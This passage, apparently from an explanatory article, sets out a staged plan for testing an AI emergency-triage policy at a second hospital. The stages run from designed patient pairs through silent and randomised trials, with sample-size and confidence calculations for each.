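A randomised trial compares what happens to people when staff use the policy with what happens when they don't, so it includes the effects of staff ignoring good advice or following bad advice. Such trials are rare. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US.

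Trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends first using silent trials and estimates from old records to select the most promising model. A trial also tests the policy in only one setting. A policy that succeeds at a hospital with plenty of doctors may still fail at one where nobody is available to see flagged patients. If a trial finds no benefit, that doesn't prove the weights are wrong, because staff may not have followed the recommendations.

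### A test plan for a second hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to adopt a triage policy from elsewhere. The hospital sees 160 emergency patients a day, of whom 8 (5%) need urgent treatment. The policy scores patients on severity, waiting time and eight other features, and flags those who should go ahead of the queue. It should flag 90% of urgent patients within 15 minutes of arrival. Reviewers who can't see the scores decide afterwards who was urgent, and they also review patients the hospital sent home.

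Clinicians from both hospitals first agree on rules for pairs of patients such as A and B, and on the limits in the table.

| Step | Cases | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designed pairs | 300 random pairs covered by the agreed rules | The policy orders every pair correctly | It gets any pair wrong |
| 2. Retraining | 30 copies with different seeds | Every copy passes step 1 | Any copy that does equally well on held-out cases fails |
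| 3. Local records | 4,000 patients, about 200 urgent | The policy beats equal weights, and some cut-off catches 90% of urgent patients while flagging at most 20% of all patients | Either condition fails |
| 4. Silent trial | 8,000 patients over 50 days, about 400 urgent | The lower 95% confidence limit on the share of urgent patients flagged is above 85% | The policy misses 20 or more of the first 100 urgent patients |
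| 5. Randomised trial | 84 days, about 670 urgent patients | Significantly more urgent patients get treatment within an hour | Reviewers link a serious injury or death to the policy, or the halfway result is extreme |

If the policy orders all 300 designed pairs correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for such pairs is about 3/300, or 1%. After any failure, the developers have to find the cause and test the corrected policy on new pairs.

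If one training run in ten would produce a policy that breaks the rules, retraining 30 times has a 96% chance of producing at least one. If such a policy appears, the developers should build the agreed rules into the training instead of just picking a policy that passes.

With local records of 200 urgent patients, the hospital can estimate the share that the policy flags to within about 4 percentage points. If the policy performs worse than equal weights, the hospital can refit the weights it listed as open to change and return to step 1.

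The hospital chose its cut-off using the old records, so it needs to test that cut-off on new patients in a silent trial. A policy that really flags 90% of urgent patients has nearly a 90% chance of passing. The early stopping rule would wrongly reject such a policy in about one trial in 500, but would reject a policy that flags only 75% in about nine trials out of ten. Staff should also check the data feed if the share of patients flagged suddenly doubles, since they may be able to detect a fault like the one with the image files without any outcome data.

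**Randomised trial.** A single queue can't follow two sets of priorities at once, so the hospital randomises days instead of patients. Each day of the week falls six times in each group. Suppose 70% of urgent patients now get treatment within an hour, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. The usual formula gives

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290 urgent patients per group

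Patients who arrive on the same day tend to have similar waits, so each one adds slightly less information. If the correlation between them is 0.02, the hospital has to multiply the number of patients it needs by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.14. That gives 331 patients, which takes 42 days per group.

The hospital looks at the results once before the trial ends, after 42 days, and stops early only if the difference between the groups has a p-value below 0.001. With such a strict limit, the extra look barely increases the risk of a false positive. If the full trial shows no benefit, the hospital should not change any weights until it has checked how often staff saw flagged patients first. If they usually did, the delay may come from a shortage of beds or doctors, which changing the weights cannot fix.
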